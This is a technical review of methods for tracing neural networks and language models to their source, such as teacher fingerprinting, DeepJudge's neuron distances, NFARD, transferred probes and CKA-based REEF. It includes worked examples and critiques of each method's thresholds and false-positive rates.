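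As a defence, they propose looking at the real images that most excite a unit. They compared the top hundred images before and after the manipulation, and their overlap scores correspond to about 91 shared images for the rifle feature and 72 for the wolf spider unit. The rifle feature's top hundred contained no penguins, and the wolf spider unit's contained one Dalmatian, in first place. This check requires suitable test images, and Bareeva and colleagues note that other researchers have used fine-tuning to change which real images excite a unit most. Still, an examiner who records activations on real images avoids the weakness that these attacks exploit.

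### What a matching picture would prove

Even if nobody has tampered with either network, the same image can activate two units most strongly although the units behave differently on other inputs. Suppose two units take a number x between 0 and 1, and one outputs x while the other outputs x¹⁰. Both have their lowest output, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so activation maximisation finds x = 1 for both. But at x = 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11.

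Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, doesn't guarantee that someone can predict its other outputs better than by always guessing the midpoint. It doesn't even guarantee that they can tell whether a given output is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Of the types of function the paper lists, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input avoid the problem completely.

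They also tested whether, in an unmodified Inception-V1, a picture synthesised for a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the picture's activations were about as different from those of the photographs as the activations of photographs from another class were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

These results undermine feature visualisation more as a way to explain a network than as a way to identify one. Identification can rely on a network's reaction to strange inputs, as long as that reaction is distinctive. The proof also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show how often separately trained networks share pictures. Thousands of matching pictures from two networks would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the pictures alone wouldn't show that the units compute the same function, and someone could in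 principle add a fooling circuit to make a network produce another model's pictures.

### Tracing a model to its teacher

*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes a more common use of optimised images. The owner generally prepares a set of test inputs using white-box access to the source model, then later sends them to the suspect model, usually with only black-box access, and compares the responses.

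*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to identify the public model a developer had built on. In transfer learning, a developer copies the early layers of an existing network, the teacher, and trains new final layers for another task. The resulting network is called the student. Unlike a student in distillation, it contains part of the teacher.

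For each candidate teacher, the examiner takes an ordinary photograph x and synthesises a second image x′ that produces nearly the same representation in the teacher's copied layers:

x′ = arg min ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖

Here F(x) is the representation of x at the end of those layers, and the program searches over images x̃. The two images can look completely different. For example, if a teacher's only feature were the sum of two input numbers, it would represent (3, 1) and (0, 4) identically, as 4. Any student built on that feature would give both pairs the same label. A network that used the difference between the numbers would get 2 and −4, and might well label the pairs differently.

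The examiner sends both images to the student and notes whether the labels match. After repeating this with many pairs, the examiner picks the teacher whose pairs match most often, if their share of matches exceeds a threshold. The method needs only the student's top label for each image. The synthesised images depend on the teacher's internal features, but the examiner identifies the teacher from the student's labels.

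Chen and colleagues built 126 students from seven teachers, including two versions of AlexNet from different publishers. They identified the correct teacher every time with 100 pairs per teacher, and 50 pairs were enough.

Picking the best of seven candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them is right. The researchers also tested 18 students whose teacher, GoogLeNet, was not on the list, and 36 networks trained from scratch. The method correctly named no teacher for 13 of the students and 31 of the networks trained from scratch. It wrongly named one for the remaining 10 of the 54 models (19%), which is a high rate if an attribution amounts to an accusation.

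Many false matches occur because a student gives the same label to any image it can't recognise. On a task with two classes, cats and dogs, 66% to 86% of the pairs made for VGG-19 also matched on students built from VGG-16, compared with 4% to 13% on a task with 100 classes.

To deal with this, Chen and colleagues discard the matched pairs that carry the most common label and require at least seven others, a threshold set by a statistical test at the 1% level. Every attribution that passed the test was correct for the 126 students, but only 41 students passed when the examiner started from random noise instead of photographs. The test rules out a student that assigns labels at random, but an unrelated network that has learned sensible features could also pass, because its labels aren't random.

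The depth of the matched layers also matters. The method still identified all 126 teachers when the developer had dropped the teacher's last block of layers, but it identified 83 when the developer had dropped two blocks. Images that match an early layer look much like the original photograph, so unrelated networks tend to give them the same label as the photograph, whereas those that match a deep layer look like noise and are more specific to the teacher. This fits the pattern in Yin and colleagues' results.

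Fine-tuning the copied layers generally made identification harder, most of all for ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and DenseNet-121. These three use batch normalisation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts the stored means and variances, which changes the representations that the images depend on. If so, the stored statistics may be a fragile way to identify a network, even when nobody has tried to remove them.

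A developer can also deliberately make a network harder to identify. In a test on 21 student networks, cropping and resizing every input reduced the number of correct identifications from 21 to 13 and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Retraining each student to push its representations away from the teacher's reduced the number to 7, and the students' average accuracy rose slightly.

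The method had more difficulty with closely related teachers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned clean teachers to contain hidden backdoors, then tried to tell which version each student came from. They were right for 19 of 27 students with backdoored teachers and 15 of 27 with clean ones. An examiner may therefore be able to tell which family a model came from, but not which member of that family.

### Images that a copy should still recognise

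*Intrinsic Examples* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead addresses a problem for companies that hand a trained classifier to an engineer, who compresses it to run on a phone or other small device. The company wants to check that the compressed model still does what the original did, without releasing its training data.

Starting from random noise, the researchers synthesise images that the original network assigns to chosen classes with near certainty. They run these images on the device and measure the percentage that still receive the intended label, which they call the intrinsic score. About ten images are usually enough for a stable score.

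The plain version optimises each image for the original weights. A more robust version adds small random changes to the weights at every step, so that the image also works for slightly altered copies of the network. A third version searches for the most harmful small changes instead of using random ones, which takes more computing.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 80.5% to 79.7%. The intrinsic score fell to 64% for the plain images and 83% with the most harmful weight changes, but stayed at 100% with random ones. Adversarial examples, an older type of test input, scored between 16% and 52%, depending on how the researchers made them.

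The researchers also simulated an attacker who alters a few weights so that the model gets particular images wrong. After a single such fault, the plain images' score dropped to 88%, while images optimised against the most harmful changes still scored 100% even with ten faults. Images that tolerate ordinary compression can therefore also fail to reveal deliberate tampering.

A high score on a compressed copy shows robustness, but identification also requires a low score on unrelated models. Several of the same researchers tested both in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). They made 100 images from a VGG-16 classifier and tested them on pruned copies of it and on a separate VGG-19. The table gives the share of images that received the intended label.

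| How they made the images | Unrelated VGG-19 | Copy with 60% of weights removed | Copy with 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 60% | 25% |
| Small weight changes, averaged gradients | 55% | 90% | 48% |
| Large weight changes, averaged gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Broad shapes removed | 16% | 66% | 29% |
| Broad shapes removed, small weight changes | 24% | 89% | 56% |

With plain images, the heavily pruned copy scored lower than the unrelated network, so no threshold could classify both correctly. Large weight changes made the images work on every copy, but the images worked just as well on VGG-19, so they could not be used to identify the network.

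Removing the low-frequency part of the images, which carries broad shapes, made them more specific. Wang and colleagues removed only about 0.4% of the frequency components, but classifiers depend heavily on these, and what one classifier learns about broad shapes tends to hold for another. When they also made small weight changes, the moderately pruned copy gave the images the intended label in 89% of tests, and VGG-19 did so in 24%.

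Robustness conflicts with uniqueness, because an image that works for many slightly different versions of a network has to rely on features they all share. In *Intrinsic Examples*, the more robust "mushroom" images contained visible mushrooms, while the plain ones were hard to recognise. Images with visible mushrooms are also more likely to work on unrelated networks. The best setting in the table is a compromise between robustness and uniqueness. VGG-19 is only one unrelated network, though the researchers chose it as the one most likely to respond like VGG-16.

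In all of these tests, as in Chen and colleagues' work, the examiner identifies a model by its responses to the images. The examiner never compares one model's images with another's.

### Comparing explanations of real photographs

*InFIP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares heatmaps that show how much each pixel of a real photograph contributed to a network's answer. The heatmaps come from Deep Taylor Decomposition, an existing method for explaining a classifier's decisions.

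The method divides the output g(x) among the pixels. It takes a reference input x′ for which the output is zero and uses the approximation

g(x) ≈ Σₚ (∂g/∂xₚ) · (xₚ − x′ₚ)

with the gradient measured at x′. In the small network from the beginning, whose output is three times the first input plus the second, the input (1, 2) gives an output of 5. With (0, 0) as the reference, the first input contributes 3 and the second contributes 2. Swapping the two middle units leaves both contributions unchanged. In a real network, the method works backwards through the layers, so the examiner needs white-box access.

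Xue and colleagues make heatmaps from both models for the same 400 photographs. They compare each pair of heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. If the average exceeds 0.85, a threshold they set by experiment, they call the suspect a pirated copy.

The scores below compare altered ImageNet classifiers with their originals.

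| Change to the model | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for 80 rounds | 0.9987 | 0.8964 |
| 60% of weights removed | 0.9814 | 0.9322 |
| 40% removed, then fine-tuned for 50 rounds | 0.9949 | 0.9175 |

All the copies score above the threshold, but ResNet-18's score falls from 0.9366 after 20 rounds of fine-tuning to 0.8964 after 80. More extensive retraining could take it below the threshold.

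The evidence for uniqueness is much weaker. Xue and colleagues report a score for only one unrelated pair, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, which scored 0.7310. They describe the two sets of heatmaps as "totally different", yet the score is closer to 1 than to 0, probably because both sets are based on the same photographs and often highlight the same object. Two ResNet-18s trained separately on the same data might score higher still. Without scores for such pairs, we can't know whether 0.85 would protect a developer from a false accusation.

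## Matching two networks neuron by neuron

An examiner who has the suspect model's file can compare its activations with the source model's directly, unit by unit, without using feature visualisations. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021; a different group from the Chen and colleagues who traced students to their teachers) presents a complete procedure for this, called DeepJudge. DeepJudge gives both models the same inputs, measures the distance between their activations, and checks whether that distance is smaller than the distances between the source and networks known to be unrelated to it.

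### Four distances

The white-box version uses four distances, all of them 0 for identical models. Let a(x) be the activation of one unit in the source model for an input x, and b(x) the activation of the unit in the same position in the suspect. The neuron output distance is the average absolute difference over n test inputs:

NOD = (1/n) Σ |a(x) − b(x)|

The neuron activation distance uses only whether each unit is on, meaning that its activation exceeds a fixed level. If S is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off, then

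NAD = (1/n) Σ |S(a(x)) − S(b(x))|

which is the share of test inputs on which one of the two units is on and the other is off.

DeepJudge's other two distances cover a whole layer. The layer output distance is the average straight-line distance between the two models' representations. The layer activation distance is the average NAD of all the layer's units.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the small network from the first section, changing the weights of its first middle unit from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit's outputs change from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, so its neuron output distance is 0.1. If a unit counts as on when its output is above 0.5, this one is still on for the first input and off for the second. Its neuron activation distance is therefore 0, because on/off comparisons don't detect small changes that don't cross the threshold. The second unit hasn't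 changed, so the layer output distance is also 0.1 and the layer activation distance is also 0.

### A test input for every neuron

Ordinary photographs would do as probe inputs, but Chen and colleagues synthesise theirs, hoping to widen the gap between copies and unrelated networks. They go through the units of a chosen layer in the source model one at a time:

1. Pick a seed at random from a set of real inputs that the source classifies with high confidence.
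2. Calculate the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input.
3. Change the input slightly in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation passes a target, then keep the input as a test. Give up after 1,000 rounds.

The target is based on the unit's highest activation on any training input, adjusted by a factor m. Chen and colleagues set m to 3 for images and 1 for speech. If m multiplies the maximum, as seems likely, a test image has to activate its unit three times as strongly as any training image did.

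This is activation maximisation, except that the search starts from a real input and stops at a target activation rather than the maximum. Nobody has to interpret the result, so DeepJudge doesn't need the blurring, shifting or realism penalties that make feature visualisations readable.

In the small network, the gradient of the first middle unit is (1, 0). Suppose its highest activation in training and m are both 1. Starting from the seed (0.5, 0.3) with a step size of 0.2, three steps take the input to (1.1, 0.3) and the activation to 1.1. The same unit in the fine-tuned copy outputs 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02. In a separately trained network, the unit in that position might have the weights (0, 1) and would then output 0.3. If "on" means above 1, all three units are off at the seed, and the test input turns on the unit in the source and the copy but not in the unrelated network.

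Making the tests took between 11 minutes for a handwritten-digit classifier and 74 minutes for a speech model. The owner only has to do this once, and running the tests on each suspect model takes almost no time.

Chen and colleagues separated copies from unrelated networks better with an early layer than with a late one, because fine-tuning changes early layers least. Deep layers worked better for tracing a student to its teacher, because unrelated networks also gave the expected labels to images matched at an early layer. DeepJudge seems to avoid that problem because it compares neurons by position, and nothing causes separately trained networks to develop the same detector in the same position.

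### The control group, the threshold and the vote

For each source model, Chen and colleagues trained 24 unrelated networks with the same architecture. Twelve started from different random weights, and twelve learned from the half of the training data that the source had not used. Feature visualisations and InFIP's heatmaps had not been tested with this comparison, which is demanding because these are the unrelated models most likely to resemble the source.

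The threshold for each distance is

τ = α × LB

where LB is a lower bound on the unrelated networks' scores, calculated with a one-sided t-test at the 99% level, and α is a multiplier, set to 0.6 for white-box distances. A distance at or below τ counts as a vote for "copy". DeepJudge calls the suspect a copy if more than half of the distances vote that way, so with four distances it takes three votes.

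For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the threshold for the neuron activation distance (NAD) is 6.14, so LB must be 6.14 / 0.6, or about 10.2. The formula limits NAD to at most 1, so the published scores must be on another scale, perhaps percentages, though the scale doesn't affect the verdicts.

The 99% lower bound of 10.2 seems to be a bound on the average score of all 24 networks, rather than a score that 99% of unrelated networks would exceed. Calculating a 99% lower bound on that average gives about 10.3, which is close. The networks with different random starts averaged 10.94, with a standard deviation of 1.74, so if their scores follow a bell curve, about a third of such networks would fall below 10.2. Most of the protection against false accusations comes from the multiplier, which Chen and colleagues chose after looking at the unrelated networks' scores. It moves the threshold to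 2.8 standard deviations below the mean of the networks with different random starts.

*Copy, Right?* also reverses the effect of the multiplier, stating that lowering α raises the false positive rate. Under its own rule, lowering α to 0.3 would halve the threshold to about 3.1. Fewer networks of any kind would score below that, so there would be fewer false alarms but more missed copies. This is presumably a wording error, but an examiner who followed the text and raised α to be cautious would falsely accuse more developers.

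### What copies and unrelated networks scored

The CIFAR-10 results are averages over several networks of each kind. After pruning, which removes the smallest weights, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network to restore its accuracy.

| Suspect model | Neuron output | Neuron activation | Layer output | Layer activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
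| All layers fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 60% of weights pruned | 0.62 | 1.65 | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| Moved to a new task (house numbers) | 0.85 | 1.08 | 2.58 | 0.64 |
| *Threshold* | *1.79* | *6.14* | *6.89* | *3.01* |
| Unrelated, different random start | 3.09 | 10.94 | 11.85 | 5.41 |
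| Unrelated, other half of the data | 3.21 | 11.09 | 12.60 | 5.37 |

The zeros in the first row are automatic because tuning only the last layer leaves all earlier activations unchanged. On neuron activation, full fine-tuning gives 0.30 and resetting the last layer before retraining gives 0.26, a difference well within the variation between copies. Pruning 60% of the weights raises the score much more, to 1.65, but this is still only about a quarter of the threshold, while unrelated networks score nearly twice the threshold.

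More fine-tuning data or a higher learning rate barely changed the neuron distances, but pruning more weights increased them quickly. The white-box distances also changed less than DeepJudge's two black-box distances, which compare only the models' outputs.

All four votes were right for every group of fine-tuned, pruned and unrelated networks on all four datasets, but some margins were narrower than those in the table. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, retrained copies averaged 0.97 on layer output, against a threshold of 1.03. A multiplier of 0.55 instead of 0.6 would have made that vote wrong. Unrelated networks scored only 1.8 times as high as these copies on layer output but 31 times as high on neuron activation, so on MNIST the on/off distances separate the two groups much more clearly.

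A unanimous vote among the four distances is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests, because two of the distances are calculated from the same differences in activation and the other two from the same on/off comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tested over 300 models, a large number for this field, but the models were small. Three of the four source models had between 108,000 and 274,000 weights. The largest, a VGG-16 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, had about 34 million, and Llama-2-7b has about 200 times as many. DeepJudge raised no false alarms on unrelated networks, but Chen and colleagues had used those same networks to set its thresholds, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on new ones.

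Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later ran that missing check in *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection*. They used half of their unrelated networks as references and the other half as suspects. DeepJudge's white-box version identified all 96 copies that kept the source's architecture and task, and flagged none of the 60 unrelated suspects.

It also detected all 12 models that Luan and colleagues had made by adapting a network to a new task, consistent with the table above.

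*DeepTaster* (2022) defines theft differently from DeepJudge. It is meant to identify networks trained on somebody else's proprietary dataset. DeepJudge treats a network as unrelated if its developer trained it from scratch, even on the source network's data, as with half of the control group.

### If the units are out of order

All four distances assume that each unit in the suspect corresponds to the unit in the same position in the source. Swapping the small network's two middle units therefore gives both an activation distance of 1, the maximum, on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Chen and colleagues tested no copies with shuffled units, so the perfect scores don't apply to copies disguised this way.

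De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, looked for ways to put shuffled units back in order. They were concerned with watermarks that depend on the units' positions, but an examiner has the same problem. Ranking the units by the size of their weights failed because the gaps between some units were as small as 0.00001, and rounding the weights changed the ranking. Learning a single input that makes every unit in a layer give a different output also failed. After only 1% more training, this method could no longer place about 90% of the units.

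One method synthesises an input for each unit that excites that unit and quiets all the others. It still worked after every change the researchers tried, but they rejected it because storing the inputs took more memory than the model itself. DeepJudge also makes one input per unit, so a model owner who uses it may already need much of this storage, although its inputs don't quiet the other units.

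De Sousa Trias and colleagues got their best results with a method that uses no inputs. For each unit in the original layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between its incoming weights and those of every unit in the shuffled layer, and picked the best match. Even when two units gave the same response to an input, their weights usually pointed in quite different directions, so the right match was easy to identify. In all the networks they tested, the method restored every unit to its original position after fine-tuning for up to a tenth of the original training time. It failed mainly under changes severe enough to harm the model. With 99% of the layer's weights removed, it still matched 99.9% of the units correctly in a VGG-16, but only 81% in a ResNet-50.

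An examiner could restore the order this way and then run DeepJudge, but would also have to reorder the unrelated networks used to set the threshold. Choosing the best available partner for each unit makes any two networks look more alike. A threshold calculated without that step would be too high, and unrelated models could fall below it and be wrongly flagged as copies.

### Copies that share a function but no neurons

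Someone who can't download a model can still copy much of what it does by sending it inputs and training a new network on its outputs. Chen and colleagues made copies this way with three techniques, but tested them only with the two black-box distances. These distances identified the copies made with two of the techniques but missed most of those made with the third. The copies from the third technique were poor imitations, though, with 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with the source's 85%.

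There is a good reason to expect the white-box distances to fail on such copies. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, it usually starts from random weights, and its training rewards it only for giving the same answers as the source. Many arrangements of units can give those answers. The small network computes 3 times the first input plus the second. A network whose middle units have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and whose output weights are 2 and 1, computes 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), which is also 3x₁ + x₂. The outputs agree on every input, but neither middle unit does the work of a unit in the original, so no reordering can make them match. (Nonlinear units rule out this exact substitution, but a large network still has many ways to approximate the same outputs.)

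In Luan and colleagues' retest, DeepJudge's white-box version identified none of nine distilled copies and none of nine copies made by querying the source. All 18 had a different architecture from the source, a ResNet-50, and Luan and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch between hidden layers. Neither study tried the white-box distances on a distilled or query-made copy with the source's architecture, so it is unclear whether they would identify one.

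### What later work kept

Luan and colleagues also compared units, but without synthesised tests. Their method, NFARD, runs about 1,000 ordinary training inputs through the source and suspect models and records each unit's activations as a vector. It then averages the straight-line distance and the cosine distance between corresponding units' vectors, and checks whether the suspect is unusually close to the source compared with five unrelated networks.

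NFARD uses the inputs on which the source model is least confident, whereas DeepJudge starts from those on which it is most confident. Both methods separated same-architecture copies perfectly, so the choice of inputs may matter much less than having the units matched. The choice does affect the time required, since NFARD took 25 to 69 seconds to select its inputs for the four architectures in the study and DeepJudge took 141 to 2,064 seconds to synthesise its own.

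| Suspects | DeepJudge (white-box) | NFARD (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same architecture and task | 96 of 96 identified | 96 of 96 |
| Transferred to a new task | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Distilled into another architecture | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Trained on the source's answers, other architecture | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Unrelated networks wrongly called copies | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

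To compare different architectures, NFARD looks for the weighted combination of the larger model's units that best reproduces each unit of the smaller one. If H₁ and H₂ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, it finds the matrix W that minimises

‖H₁Wᵀ − H₂‖

and measures the distance that remains. The idea is that a copy's units should be combinations of the source's units, while an unrelated network's should not.

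The 18 successes in the table are less convincing than they look, because with enough units this fit works for any network. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the small network's middle units output the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a unit from any other network outputs 7 and −2 on those inputs, seven times the first list minus twice the second reproduces its outputs exactly. The same can happen whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. NFARD uses 1,000 inputs, and the layer it uses has 2,048 units in a standard ResNet-50. Luan and colleagues report distances of 1 to 20 for unrelated reference networks after the fit, and almost 0 for copies. But those references had the source's architecture, unlike the distilled copies. The 60 unrelated suspects averaged a distance of 129, which suggests that NFARD compared them without the fit. A fair test would include unrelated networks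 with the copies' architectures, and more inputs than units.

For language models, *FNF* (2026) compares groups of neurons that activate together instead of matching individual neurons. Rearranging the weights doesn't change which neurons activate together, and the method identifies Qwen models of different sizes as members of one family.

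## Comparing whole layers when neurons do not line up

An examiner can also compare two whole layers without matching their individual units. REEF does this for language models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). A simpler method is to train a classifier on the source model's representations and test it on the suspect's. The classifier recognised ordinary fine-tuned copies, but it still depends on the order of the units.

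### Moving a classifier from one model to another

In the paper that introduced REEF, Zhang and colleagues first tried the classifier. They joined each question in TruthfulQA to a truthful answer and, separately, to a false one, ran the texts through Llama-2-7b, and recorded the representations at layer 18. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the data to tell truthful answers from false ones using only the representations. They kept the remaining fifth for testing, then applied the same classifier to other models' representations.

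The simplest version is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the layer's 4,096 activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and labels an answer truthful if the total exceeds a threshold. It works on a second model only if truthful and false answers differ in the same direction in that model's activations as in Llama-2-7b's.

| Model that supplied the representations | Relation to Llama-2-7b | Accuracy |
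|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Source | 80.0% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | Fine-tuned | 76.4% |
| Chinese-llama-2-7b | Fine-tuned | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Fine-tuned | 74.4% |
| Xwinlm-7b | Fine-tuned | 74.2% |
| Internlm-7b | Unrelated | 50.9% |
| Mistral-7b | Unrelated | 50.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-7b | Unrelated | 50.6% |
| Baichuan-2-7b | Unrelated | 45.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues round the fine-tuned models' accuracy to about 80%, which is slightly too high for the linear classifier. Three nonlinear classifiers showed the same pattern.

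The training and test layers didn't have to match. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers at layers 18, 24 and 30, and tested each one at all three depths. The fine-tuned models scored between 66% and 76% in every combination, and the unrelated models between 45% and 54%. With Llama-2-13b as the source, the fine-tuned models scored between 72% and 83%, and the unrelated models between 43% and 54%.

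Tang and colleagues describe EasyDetector, a 2024 method that also assesses a model's origin by how well a classifier transfers to it. The classifier is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's representations.

### Why a copy can fail the classifier test

The classifier needs exactly 4,096 numbers as input. It can't process Sheared-llama-1.3b or Sheared-llama-2.7b, which represent each token with 2,048 and 2,560 numbers respectively, even though both are cut-down versions of the source model, Llama-2-7b.

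Reordering the units causes a worse problem, because the classifier still gives an answer. In the small network from the first section, the middle layer represents the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) by the same pairs of numbers. Suppose the correct answers for these inputs are yes, no, no, yes. A classifier that subtracts the second activation from the first and answers "yes" if the result is positive gets all four right. Swapping the two units changes the representations to (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same classifier answers no, yes, yes, no. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although the network's output hasn't changed on any input.

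Shuffling the units in a layer of 4,096 would pair nearly every classifier weight with the wrong activation. Accuracy would probably fall to about 50%, so an exact copy would look like an unrelated model. Training a new classifier on the suspect would avoid this mismatch, but it would only show whether the suspect distinguishes truthful answers from false ones, which many unrelated models also do.

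### Comparing tables of similarities

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the problem by never comparing a unit in one network with its counterpart in the other. They first measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and then compare the two sets of similarities:

1. Give both models the same n probe inputs. Write the source's activations as a table X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and the suspect's as a table Y.
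2. Subtract each column's mean from every entry in that column.
3. For each pair of inputs, multiply their two rows together unit by unit and add up the products. This gives the tables K = XXᵀ for the source and L = YYᵀ for the suspect.
4. Write each table as one long row of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two rows.

The result is linear CKA:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

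where each sum covers all pairs of inputs i and j. This is the same cosine that PCS takes of two models' weights. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the same geometric reading, and puts the score between 0 and 1.

K and L are both n × n however many units the layers have, so the layers can differ in width. The method also works on other tables. For example, Xu and colleagues note in their survey that AWM uses a version of CKA to compare weight matrices.

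Papers often write the formula with a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), where HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n does the centring in place of step 2. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, which leaves the formula above. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Linear CKA uses the simplest one, the sum of products in step 3.

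Kornblith and colleagues also show that the numerator can be calculated another way:

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = ‖YᵀX‖²

The right-hand side takes the dot product of every unit's activations in one model with every unit's activations in the other, then sums the squares. CKA in effect compares each unit with every unit in the other model, whereas DeepJudge compares it only with the unit in the same position. Because the numerator is a sum of squares, the score can't be negative.

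### The calculation on the small network

For the four inputs, each of the small network's middle units has a mean activation of 0, so centring changes nothing. The table K is:

| | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(−1, 0)** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **(0, −1)** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The squares of the entries add up to 8. We can now compare this layer with three others.

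| Second layer | Its activations on the four inputs | Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two units, swapped | (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 8 | 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1 |
| One unit | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 8 | 8 / (√8 · √16) = 0.71 |
| Another single unit | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 / (√8 · √16) = 0 |

Swapping the units does not change K. The unit with outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 gives opposite numbers for (1, 0) and (−1, 0), as the original layer does. But it gives the same number for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the original layer distinguishes. The last unit gives the same number for both inputs in each pair that the original layer represents as opposites.

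Centring matters because many units have activations well above or below zero on every input. Suppose we add 10 to every activation of the original layer's first unit and of the last unit in the table. Neither change affects how the inputs differ from one another. Without centring, the score for this pair would rise from 0 to 0.99, because every entry in both tables would be close to 100. Subtracting the means brings the score back to 0.

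### What leaves the score unchanged

If P is a matrix that reorders the source's units and c is a positive number that multiplies all their activations, then

(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

(cX)(cX)ᵀ = c²XXᵀ

In the first line, Pᵀ undoes the reordering, so K doesn't change. In the second, every entry of K gains a factor of c², which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. The first line also holds if P is any rotation of the activation space, because PPᵀ = I for rotations too.

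Zhang and colleagues call the second property invariance to "column-wise scaling", but their proof multiplies all the columns by the same number. Scaling units by different amounts can change the score. If someone triples the incoming weights of the small network's first middle unit and divides its outgoing weight by three, the network's output stays the same, but its CKA with the original falls to 0.78. (Whether this works on a large language model depends on the functions that lie between the two sets of weights.)

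Some measures also ignore unequal scaling and every other reversible linear mixing of the units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, because it then gives almost every layer the same score. NFARD's fitted combinations of units had the same weakness. REEF uses 200 inputs and has 4,096 units, far more units than inputs, so such a measure would be useless there, whereas CKA still gives different scores to different layers.

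### A measure built to find likeness between unrelated networks

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar representations, not to trace copies. Earlier measures had shown little similarity between such networks.

One check used ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of several measures that use canonical correlation, an older technique.

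They also found that CKA between separately trained networks approached 1 as the networks got wider. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, had similar early layers, although neither resembled an untrained network much.

CKA became popular for detecting what separately trained networks have in common, and this ability is a drawback in a fingerprint. Experiments are needed to measure how much lower such networks score than copies.

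CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, these were the directions on which the networks agreed. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Much of the CKA score may therefore come from the task both networks learned, and it may be higher still if one network was copied from the other.

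### How REEF applies it to language models

REEF requires no training. The examiner runs 200 texts from TruthfulQA through both models and records each text's representation at layer 18. Tang and colleagues describe this representation as the vector for the last token, which can contain information from all the earlier text. The examiner calculates linear CKA between the two sets of 200 vectors and treats a high score as a sign of descent.

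The working cut-off is about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues sort their results into scores above 0.8, between 0.5 and 0.8, and below 0.5, but they don't derive the 0.5 from a statistical test. Tang and colleagues also use 0.5 as the dividing line. In the small network, the single unit with values 1, −1, 1, −1 would pass on its own, with a score of 0.71.

The owner of Llama-2-7b needs to store only the 200 vectors, which take up 3.125 MiB by Tang and colleagues' count. Because linear CKA uses only the table of similarities, which has 40,000 entries, an owner could store that instead and would not have to give the examiner any activations.

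Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with six models derived from it and six unrelated ones. The derived models included chat and programming versions and a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. The unrelated models were Baichuan-2-7b, Qwen-1.5-7b, Internlm-2-7b, Mistral-7b, Falcon-7b and MPT-7b.

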